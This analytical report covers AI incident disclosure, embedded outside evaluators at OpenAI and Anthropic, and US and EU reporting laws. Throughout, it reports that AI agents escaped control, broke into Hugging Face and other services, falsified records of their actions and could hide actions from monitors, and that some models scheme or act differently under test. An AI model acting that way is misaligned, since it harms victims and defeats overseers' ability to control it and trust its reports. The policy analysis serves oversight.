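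The strongest objection to mandatory reporting is that punishment makes companies hide problems. Timothy Laseter, also at Virginia, told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be for companies to conceal problems because reporting them automatically triggered penalties or shutdowns. METR's investigators had a similar worry when they edited their report.

Whether punishment discourages disclosure depends on what the law punishes. Suppose a company finds an incident that nobody else knows about, and reporting it would cost 10 in fines and lost business. If it stays silent, outsiders have a one-in-four chance of finding out. Silence is then cheaper on average unless getting caught costs more than 40. If the regulator treats prompt reports leniently, so that reporting costs only 4, a penalty of just over 16 for concealment is enough to make reporting cheaper. Lenient treatment of reports and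 harsh penalties for concealment therefore work together to encourage disclosure.

But a penalty for concealment alone would give companies a reason not to look for incidents. Willison sees two possible explanations for why OpenAI didn't tell RubyGems about the attack. Either OpenAI still couldn't find it in its records after the other cases had come out, or it knew and chose not to tell. The penalty would apply only in the second case, so the law would also need to require companies to keep records and search them, and penalize those that don't.

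Leniency should not come at the victims' expense. A regulator can waive a fine without RubyGems losing anything, but if the law shields the company from lawsuits, RubyGems has to pay for its own clean-up. Lawmakers could follow the crash investigators' example and keep incident reports out of court while still letting victims sue on other evidence. Individual engineers could have the stronger protection that pilots get, because a company learns of many faults only when someone junior is willing to admit a mistake.

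Early reports will contain errors, so the system also needs a way to correct them. OpenAI revised its account of the Hugging Face attack several times, for instance to add that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that such changes are not a failure if the company dates them, so readers can see what it knew at each point. Companies will report sooner if they can correct honest mistakes without a penalty.

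### What press-based databases miss

Public databases of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, rely heavily on news reports. They are useful collections of examples, but they can't include cases that no journalist knows about. The Medicare breach would have been missing for more than three months. The wiki case came to light because the agents had written on a public website. If they had written on a company's private network instead, outsiders could not have found it.

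Journalists may also report an incident without knowing that AI was involved. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* covered the attack in May, when nobody had publicly linked it to AI agents. Anyone compiling AI incidents that month would have had no reason to include it. Small harms are even easier to miss. If a chatbot gives a thousand people slightly wrong tax advice, each may pay a little too much without learning why.

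Press reports can also get details wrong. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported "thousands" of agents on the message board, but Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200. TechRadar credited RubyGems with the September report, although the passage it quotes refers to the RubyGems team as a separate group. A database that copied these articles would record the wrong size for one incident and the wrong discoverer for another.

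Counts over time are especially easy to misread because recent incidents have had less time to become public. Suppose 20 incidents happen every month, and half become public at once while the other half take three months. At the end of September, a chart by date of occurrence would show 20 incidents for June but only 10 each for July, August and September. Incidents would appear to have halved even though the rate had not changed.

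## Who does the watching, and with what access

The people best placed to notice a fault in an AI model work for the company that made it. They can read its training records and question its engineers, but their employer decides what they may publish. Academics can publish almost anything but usually see only the finished product. The table compares the main candidates for monitoring AI companies, though every row has exceptions.

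| Who watches | Access | Expertise | Who can put pressure on them | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | Nearly everything | Very high | Their managers | What the company approves |
| Outside evaluators, such as METR | Whatever they can negotiate | High, in a few subjects | The company, which can end their access | Depends on the agreement |
| Government institutes | Early versions of models, if the company agrees | High, and may include secret knowledge of weapons | Politicians, and companies that can stop cooperating | Broad, except for official secrets |
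| Commercial auditors | What the client shows them | High in auditing, variable in AI | The client, who pays them | Usually what the client allows |
| Academics | Released models | High | Their funders | Almost anything |
| Journalists | What their sources tell or show them | Variable | Owners and litigants | Almost anything they can confirm |
| Whistleblowers | Their own part of the company | High | Their employer | Limited by contracts and fear of dismissal |

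A company can produce figures that nobody else can. OpenAI reports, for instance, that agents working alone succeed at 79% of its tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of its tasks in writing code for the systems that run finished models. But OpenAI made these estimates itself, so outsiders have to trust them.

Competitors have the expertise to check one another. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. But they tested only models that were already public, and neither has much reason to let a competitor study an unreleased one.

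Government institutes need a company's cooperation, though not its money. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* describes one such arrangement from 2024. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists the US and UK institutes among the outsiders that tested its o3 model before release, along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. The UK AI Security Institute was free to publish its unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, but it depended on OpenAI for an early copy of the model with the cyber filters switched off.

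The US institute, CAISI, also has little money. ChinaTalk mentioned a figure of $10 million in September, far below the $84 million a year that Fist and colleagues recommend. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices the company charges customers. At that rate, $10 million would cover about 17 researchers for 250 working days.

An evaluator may also need to hide its test questions from the developer, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Otherwise the developer could train its next model on them, and a good score would mean little. Keeping the questions secret is especially hard for an evaluator who works at the developer's offices on the developer's laptops.

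### The September pledges

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would admit such evaluators and give them the same access as an employee. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

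Altman's phrase "employee-like access" could mean several things, because a new marketing recruit doesn't have the same access as a researcher. METR suggested in October that evaluators should ideally see the same code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions, according to Mother Jones.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had already asked for more than that on 18 September, when they signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to all frontier companies. They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, such as the senior staff who assess similar risks, except only for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They also want evaluators to be able to talk candidly with staff one to one.

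The other four conditions concern evaluators' independence and their reports. No frontier company may own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds. Companies should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to go directly to the company's board. A company may redact a report only within a time limit and on narrow grounds, such as security or critical intellectual property, and it must not retaliate against an evaluator for an unflattering report, for example by suing.

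Narayanan and Kokotajlo both signed, as did Joy Buolamwini of Gender Shades. Optimists, pessimists and critics of present harms therefore agree on fairly detailed terms of access, terms that the joint essay in Asterisk had not specified. The head of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff also signed, and both organisations would benefit from the access requested.

### Why testing the finished model comes too late

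Apollo Research tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, which researchers call *scheming*. Until recently, outside testers like Apollo often received a model only shortly before its public release. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because by then a company may have used the model internally for a long time, and a scheming model might already have tampered with its successor's training.

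Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. An evaluator can't learn this by questioning the model. Apollo Research also thinks evaluators need deeper access because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Examining a model's internal workings might show whether it does the right thing for the right reason.

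The Hugging Face attack supports this argument, because the main model involved was an unreleased OpenAI model. But OpenAI's own staff already had all the access an evaluator would want, and they still misread the alarms. Embedded evaluators would have helped only if they had interpreted the same evidence better, or at least more suspiciously.

Testing before release still finds other faults, such as the weak safeguards that SecureBio found in a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. Apollo also stood to benefit from its argument, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

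Evaluators can also get deep access without working inside a company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company was about to release a model. The companies decided what private information METR could disclose.

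### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The company linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord of September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months, according to the group's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls and whether tests can provoke such behaviour. They will also look for attempts at subversion during OpenAI's internal use of its models, and study whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it couldn't answer. Counting from the day of the announcement,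 the four months would end in mid-March 2027 at the earliest.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It can choose what to investigate within that run. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this arrangement was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed to an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

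Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

All four projects concern alignment and safeguards, so someone who worries mostly about discrimination, jobs or the quality of medical advice will learn little from this first round. But that person might still want to know whether OpenAI's agents are likely to break into another government website.

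The table compares the terms for Apollo with the forum's conditions and Anthropic's terms for METR. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives more details of Apollo's access, and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives most of Anthropic's terms.

| Term | Minimum conditions | OpenAI's terms for Apollo | Anthropic's terms for METR |
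|---|---|---|---|
| Access | That of highly privileged employees | Limited to agreed claims, models and periods | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams |
| What the company can withhold | Sensitive data about customers and other third parties | Information it can't share for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
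| Talking to staff | Candid and one to one | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | The company encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues |
| Redactions | On narrow grounds, within a time limit | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because it is unfavourable | On narrowly defined grounds |
| Response to redactions | Evaluators disclose the terms of their work | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | METR can dispute them publicly |

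Altman's pledge covers only access, not how long evaluators stay or what they publish. The agreements fall short even on access. Sydney Von Arx, who helped trace the RubyGems attack, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees differ in what they can see, but few need permission to speak to a colleague.

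Apollo also accepted an unusual restriction on publishing what it learns in conversation. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a team switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was a trade secret or something embarrassing.

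OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns, and says that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. There is indeed no binding standard, but OpenAI had examples it could have followed. The forum had published its conditions two months earlier, METR had made a proposal in October, and Anthropic had already agreed to broader terms.

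The lack of experience is a better reason to start small. OpenAI's previous attempt was smaller still. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research tested, from 21 July to 11 August, the company's system for monitoring agents. Staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They wrote a 61-page report for the company but published only a broad summary, and they weren't allowed to reveal what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo's right to discuss redactions is a clear improvement.

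Two people with a chaperone still found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, though METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes. A company's customers benefit when such flaws are found, even if the public never reads the full report.

### What Anthropic has done

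Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops and office space, and Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. According to Reuters, both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, but Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

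Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. METR is the only one in the highest, and the others have much less freedom. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish, which falls short of the full editorial control the forum asked for. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. It is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

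Readers still can't check everything METR reports, as Anthropic's redactions to the November assessment showed. But METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, so working there doesn't seem to have silenced it.

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also promised independent evaluations when they signed the White House accord. A promise of evaluation can be much weaker than a promise of employee-like access, as OpenAI's November agreements show.

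### Who pays, and who chooses

The forum's conditions forbid payment that depends on the findings, but they seem to allow a fixed fee, which can still put pressure on an evaluator who hopes for more work. Suppose a company renews its evaluator's contract with 90% probability each year. The evaluator can then expect an average of nine more years of fees. If a harsh report lowers the chance of the next renewal to 50%, that average falls to five. The evaluator loses four expected years of fees, even though no payment depended on the findings.

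Evaluators who turn down such fees need another source of money. In December 2024 Apollo Research (2024) was looking for philanthropists who would each commit millions of dollars over the long term, and its leaders were spending a lot of time on fundraising. A group in that position may struggle to send six people to one company for four months.

Ownership creates a different problem. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire declined, which suggests it values its independence. But its investors and staff now know roughly what OpenAI might pay, and a future offer could depend on staying on good terms with OpenAI.

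Access can influence evaluators much as payment can. An evaluator with a desk at a frontier company can do research that few others can, and loses that opportunity if the company ends the arrangement. Even in the six-day Hugging Face inquiry, the investigators' concern about future invitations affected how they edited their report.

Anthropic wants evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the companies they evaluate, and says they shouldn't hold shares in them. This helps, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators. A levy on all frontier companies could pay for the evaluations instead, and an outside body could choose the evaluators. Companies then couldn't pressure an evaluator by withholding a fee or refusing to renew a contract.

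### A small pool of evaluators

METR has worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. In September, ChinaTalk referred to METR's "monopoly on trust". Apollo has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK institute.

Some concentration is reasonable because scheming is a specialised subject. Apollo Research argues that a single outside group can build expertise, use it at several companies, and notice when one company neglects a precaution that another takes. Apollo adds that this works only if outside assessment becomes normal, because a specialist can't spread its effort across developers if only one of them cooperates.

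The drawback is the small number of researchers. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company, because big banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of practice with them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he warns that six people will struggle even to keep up with the documents. He expects them to find real problems in the areas they reach, but says readers may wrongly assume that the rest is fine.

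Relying on a few organisations also spreads their mistakes. ITPro has traced the misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to one testing firm, Irregular. If the three companies had each built their own tests, they would probably have made different errors, and one might have noticed another's in time.

### Whistleblowers and the October dismissals

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. Von Arx says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator who has read a thousand documents may not know that an important one is missing, but the engineer who wrote it does.

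OpenAI's terms make such tips risky. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a manager's mistake would therefore have to let the company know. The forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation and call for candid conversations with staff, but they don't explicitly protect the staff.

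Employees have had reason to be cautious about speaking up. Until May 2024, OpenAI's agreements contained clauses that required employees to stay silent and let the company cancel stock options it had already granted. Altman said removing the clauses would help people feel comfortable raising concerns, The Decoder reports.

In October 2026, reports emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety. The circumstances remain disputed. All three later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Boise State Public Radio, he called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" after the November announcement and said OpenAI wanted to abandon it quietly.

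Their criticism doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed them. Former employees may be angry with a company for other reasons, and a company may have reasons for a dismissal that it can't discuss. But Korbak's main complaint is easy to check against the published terms, which are narrower than what Altman promised. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, employees who saw three safety colleagues leave may be more reluctant to talk to an evaluator.

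An employee who doesn't trust any official channel can still go to the press. In October, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on a set of OpenAI's internal Slack messages, so a journalist had seen some of the material that OpenAI's official assessors can't read. But leaks are a poor substitute for regular access, because the leaker chooses what to reveal and a reporter can't ask for next month's messages to see whether anything has changed.

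### Are several watchers better than one?

Suppose a company's systems contain 100 serious faults, and each evaluator has a 60% chance of finding any given one. One evaluator would find about 60. A second, working independently, would find about 24 of the remaining 40, and a third about 10 of the remaining 16. Together, the three would find about 94.

Real evaluators aren't that independent, because they often see the same evidence. Suppose 30 of the 100 faults leave traces only in Slack or in employees' memories, and the evaluators have access to neither. One evaluator could find 60 of the other 70, but a second and third would add only about 10 more, for a total of 70. A single evaluator with full access and the same success rate would find about 86. In this example, giving one evaluator full access uncovers more faults than giving three the same limited access.

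More evaluators also mean more chances for secrets to leak. Reuters reports that AI companies fear evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to competitors. If every team brings a similar risk, a fifth team may not be worth adding even if a second is. A company could limit the danger by keeping the most sensitive material in a secure room, or by using software that lets evaluators test a model without copying it. Apollo Research suggests methods like these and says that fields such as cybersecurity have solved similar problems.

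OpenAI's four assessors mostly have different tasks, so they do little to check one another's work. METR is examining one large training run, Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests, and Goodfire is looking inside the models. This covers more ground than giving all four the same task, but if METR misses something in that run, the others may have no reason to look there. Apollo's work on training could overlap with METR's, and it would be useful if both teams examined some of the same records and published any disagreement.

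Different kinds of watcher can also make up for one another's weaknesses. For example, outside researchers connected the RubyGems attack to OpenAI, but only four months after the victim noticed the attack. An embedded evaluator might have made the connection much sooner, but only if someone had thought to let the evaluator search the logs.

Having several evaluators is less of a safeguard if the company can choose which ones to work with. A company that dislikes one group's report can give the next project to another, and the public may never learn why. Evaluators could make this harder by publishing their terms of access and announcing when a company reduces or ends that access.

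## What the law requires companies to disclose

Unlike an evaluator's contract, which a company can decline to renew, a disclosure law is mandatory. In July 2025, only China and the EU required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, and Congress is considering another. The American laws mostly cover catastrophes, so they can miss ordinary harms and break-ins like those of 2026.

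### The rules in December 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which became law on 29 September 2025, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. All of these developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

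SB 53 doesn't specify what companies must promise in their frameworks. According to an analysis of an earlier draft, written for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards and only required companies to explain whether and how they manage the risks. But the state can fine a large company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to keep its promises and also to make them vague.

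Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the bill's framework as voluntary. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verifiers and until 1 December 2027 to finish the main work on the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

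New York and Illinois have laws similar to SB 53, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, according to the December 2025 signing announcement from Governor Kathy Hochul's office. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. The table leaves out Illinois's SB 315 because it is similar to SB 53.

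The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed.

| Rule | Who is covered | What goes to whom | Deadline for incidents | Outside checks | Maximum penalty | Status |
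|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Frameworks and model reports to the public; incidents and internal risk summaries to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None required | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verifiers and auditors | Applications and registrations to the state | None | Voluntary for developers | None for declining a check | Signed; verifier criteria due May 2027 |
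| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety protocols to the public; incidents to the state | 72 hours | A state office assesses developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | Providers of models with systemic risk | Summary of training data to the public; safety documents and serious incidents to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
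| White House accord | The six companies that signed | No legal duty | None | An external auditor | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with more duties for the largest | Risk plans and model information to the public; incidents to regulators | 15 days or 24 hours in the June draft | Independent verification organisations | $1 million per violation per day in the June draft | Proposed |

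Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) calls it nonbinding, so a company that ignored it would risk embarrassment but not a fine.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first released the FRONTIER Act in June as part of a 269-page discussion draft. Obernolte introduced it as a separate bill on 23 July (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, he hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might reach the House floor in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

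### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, but it may not have been required to, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. The AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents", but lawmakers defined that term for AI systems, meaning products with a particular use, and didn't adapt the definition when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release.

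The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property might apply to the Hugging Face attack, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents didn't damage any.

The guidelines of the European Commission, which enforces these rules, also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, as does the code of practice. The code gives a signatory five days to report a breach after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI learned of its role on 20 July, so it would have had until 25 July. Neither document binds the courts, but the institute considers them the most authoritative reading until a court rules.

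There is also some doubt about whether the act covered the models. It applies to models on the EU market, and the main model in the attack was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. But some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The institute argues that Sol's part in the attack was enough to trigger the duty to report, and that the report would have to cover the internal model too. If every agent had run on the internal model, OpenAI might have had no duty to report. This is a serious gap, because a company's most capable models are often unreleased.

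OpenAI did not report the RubyGems attack to the AI Office and hasn't said whether it reported the Medicare breach. The institute thinks uncertainty about the law may be part of the reason.

Hugging Face, as the victim, may also have had a duty to report the incident. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that under EU and UK data protection law, an organisation normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires the organisations it covers to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. These deadlines are the same whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. But Hugging Face is an American company and was still checking whether customers' data had been affected, so it isn't clear that either deadline applied. Hugging Face also couldn't have named OpenAI in a report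 until it knew who had attacked it.

Under California's SB 53, a 15-day reporting deadline would have expired on 4 August, but the attack poorly fits the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one kind of conduct the law addresses, but nothing suggests that they did harm on anything like that scale.

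SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their actions during a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception. However, the law covers such deception only if it also demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The institute thinks a developer can't judge this with confidence. It would be equally hard for the state to prove that a company had judged it wrongly.

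SB 53 can miss ordinary disasters too. If a model gave bad advice about drug doses and 60 patients died, the deaths would probably not count, because the model did not help with a weapon, commit a crime or cyberattack on its own, or escape control. The EU's definition is better for people who worry mainly about faulty medical tools, because it counts even a single death that a model caused indirectly, but it is weaker on cyberattacks.

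### What an incident report contains

Even if OpenAI had reported the attack to California, the state might not have learned much. SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Adding to the report later is optional. The public can't request these reports and will see only anonymised annual totals, starting in 2027. Because the reporting threshold is so high, the first totals could well be zero.

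The institute wants California to list observable events instead, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model getting around its developer's controls, and make companies report them even if no one is harmed. Companies would also have to make reasonable efforts to detect incidents. The state could investigate incidents and confidentially warn other developers about a shared weakness. SB 53 currently doesn't let the state share incident reports with other developers.

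On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to consider a broader definition of critical safety incidents that would include the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The resulting recommendations go much further than disclosure. They include baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, and power to order an emergency shutdown or limit the use of AI that designs its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They aren't law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor may have to decide what to do with them.

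### Enforcement so far

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His two claims rest on older, general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

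The complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. To judge how serious they were, the public would need at least a date, a description and the outcome for each case.

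Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted each misled customer as a violation, a million customers would mean $2.5 billion per defendant. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

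At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over more familiar harms, including dangerous medical advice and harm to children. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, Reuters reported on 30 September. The European Commission gained the power to fine companies under the rules for general-purpose models only on 2 August, after the Hugging Face attack.

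These cases show that governments can act without a disclosure law, but lawsuits are a slow way to collect information. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena in October, three months after the attack, and accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation. A lawsuit also depends on someone having kept good records. HSF Kramer expects future disputes to depend on what safeguards a company had in place and why.

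### Costs, secrets and free speech

SB 53's compliance costs favour large companies, but they are unlikely to determine which companies survive, because the law's heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue. A company can also include the required information in the safety document it already publishes with a new model. If compliance cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01% for one earning $20 billion.

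The objection may become stronger as training becomes more efficient. The institute expects models below California's threshold to surpass today's best soon. If legislators lower the threshold to keep up, the law will cover smaller companies. Audits would also cost far more than a web page. The June draft of the federal bill would have required the largest companies to hire auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

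SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets, but a company must normally describe what it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A court could later check whether a redaction was justified, but until then readers have to trust the company.

Confidential reports to a regulator carry less commercial risk than public ones, but they are less useful to researchers, customers and other companies. A regulator could partly fix this by publishing the facts of an incident and withholding the technical details. For example, it could disclose that an agent broke into a government website without explaining how the agent escaped.

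Some companies also object that disclosure laws force them to speak. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to make advertisers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and similar categories, because the law required them to express opinions on contentious subjects.

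By that standard, a state should be able to require the date and a plain description of a break-in. A published judgement about whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is more like an opinion, so that part of SB 53 looks more vulnerable to legal challenge. The law's supporters can reply that companies choose their own methods for assessing risk and already publish similar judgements. xAI is challenging California's law on training data on both free speech and trade secret grounds, so the outcome could affect other disclosure laws.

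### One national rule?

A company that operates in several states may have to report the same incident under different definitions and deadlines. It could meet both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline by reporting within 72 hours, but its lawyers would still have to check each definition. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by allowing California to let companies comply with a federal reporting rule instead of reporting separately to the state, if the federal rule is at least as strict.

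Obernolte and Trahan's draft would go further and bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, though states could still regulate how people use AI. It is Congress's third recent attempt to restrict state AI laws, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add one to a defence bill also failed.

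A single national definition would save companies work and make incident figures easier to compare. But if Congress blocked the state laws without replacing them, it would do more harm than good, because no federal law now requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. The federal transparency and audit requirements in the June draft would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. If a national definition were as narrow as California's, states could not easily correct it.

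### Which objections are really about licensing?

The free speech objection applies mainly to disclosure rules, since a government can refuse a licence without making a company publish anything. Delay is mainly a problem with licensing, because a company can keep its product on sale when it files an incident report. Licensing also requires officials to decide in advance which models are safe enough, whereas SB 53 lets each company explain its own approach.

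Disclosure and licensing laws both cost money and put secrets at risk, but a licensing authority would probably need to see more of a company's information. A mandatory audit is a form of disclosure if it ends in a published report, but it works like a licence if the company can't release its model without passing.

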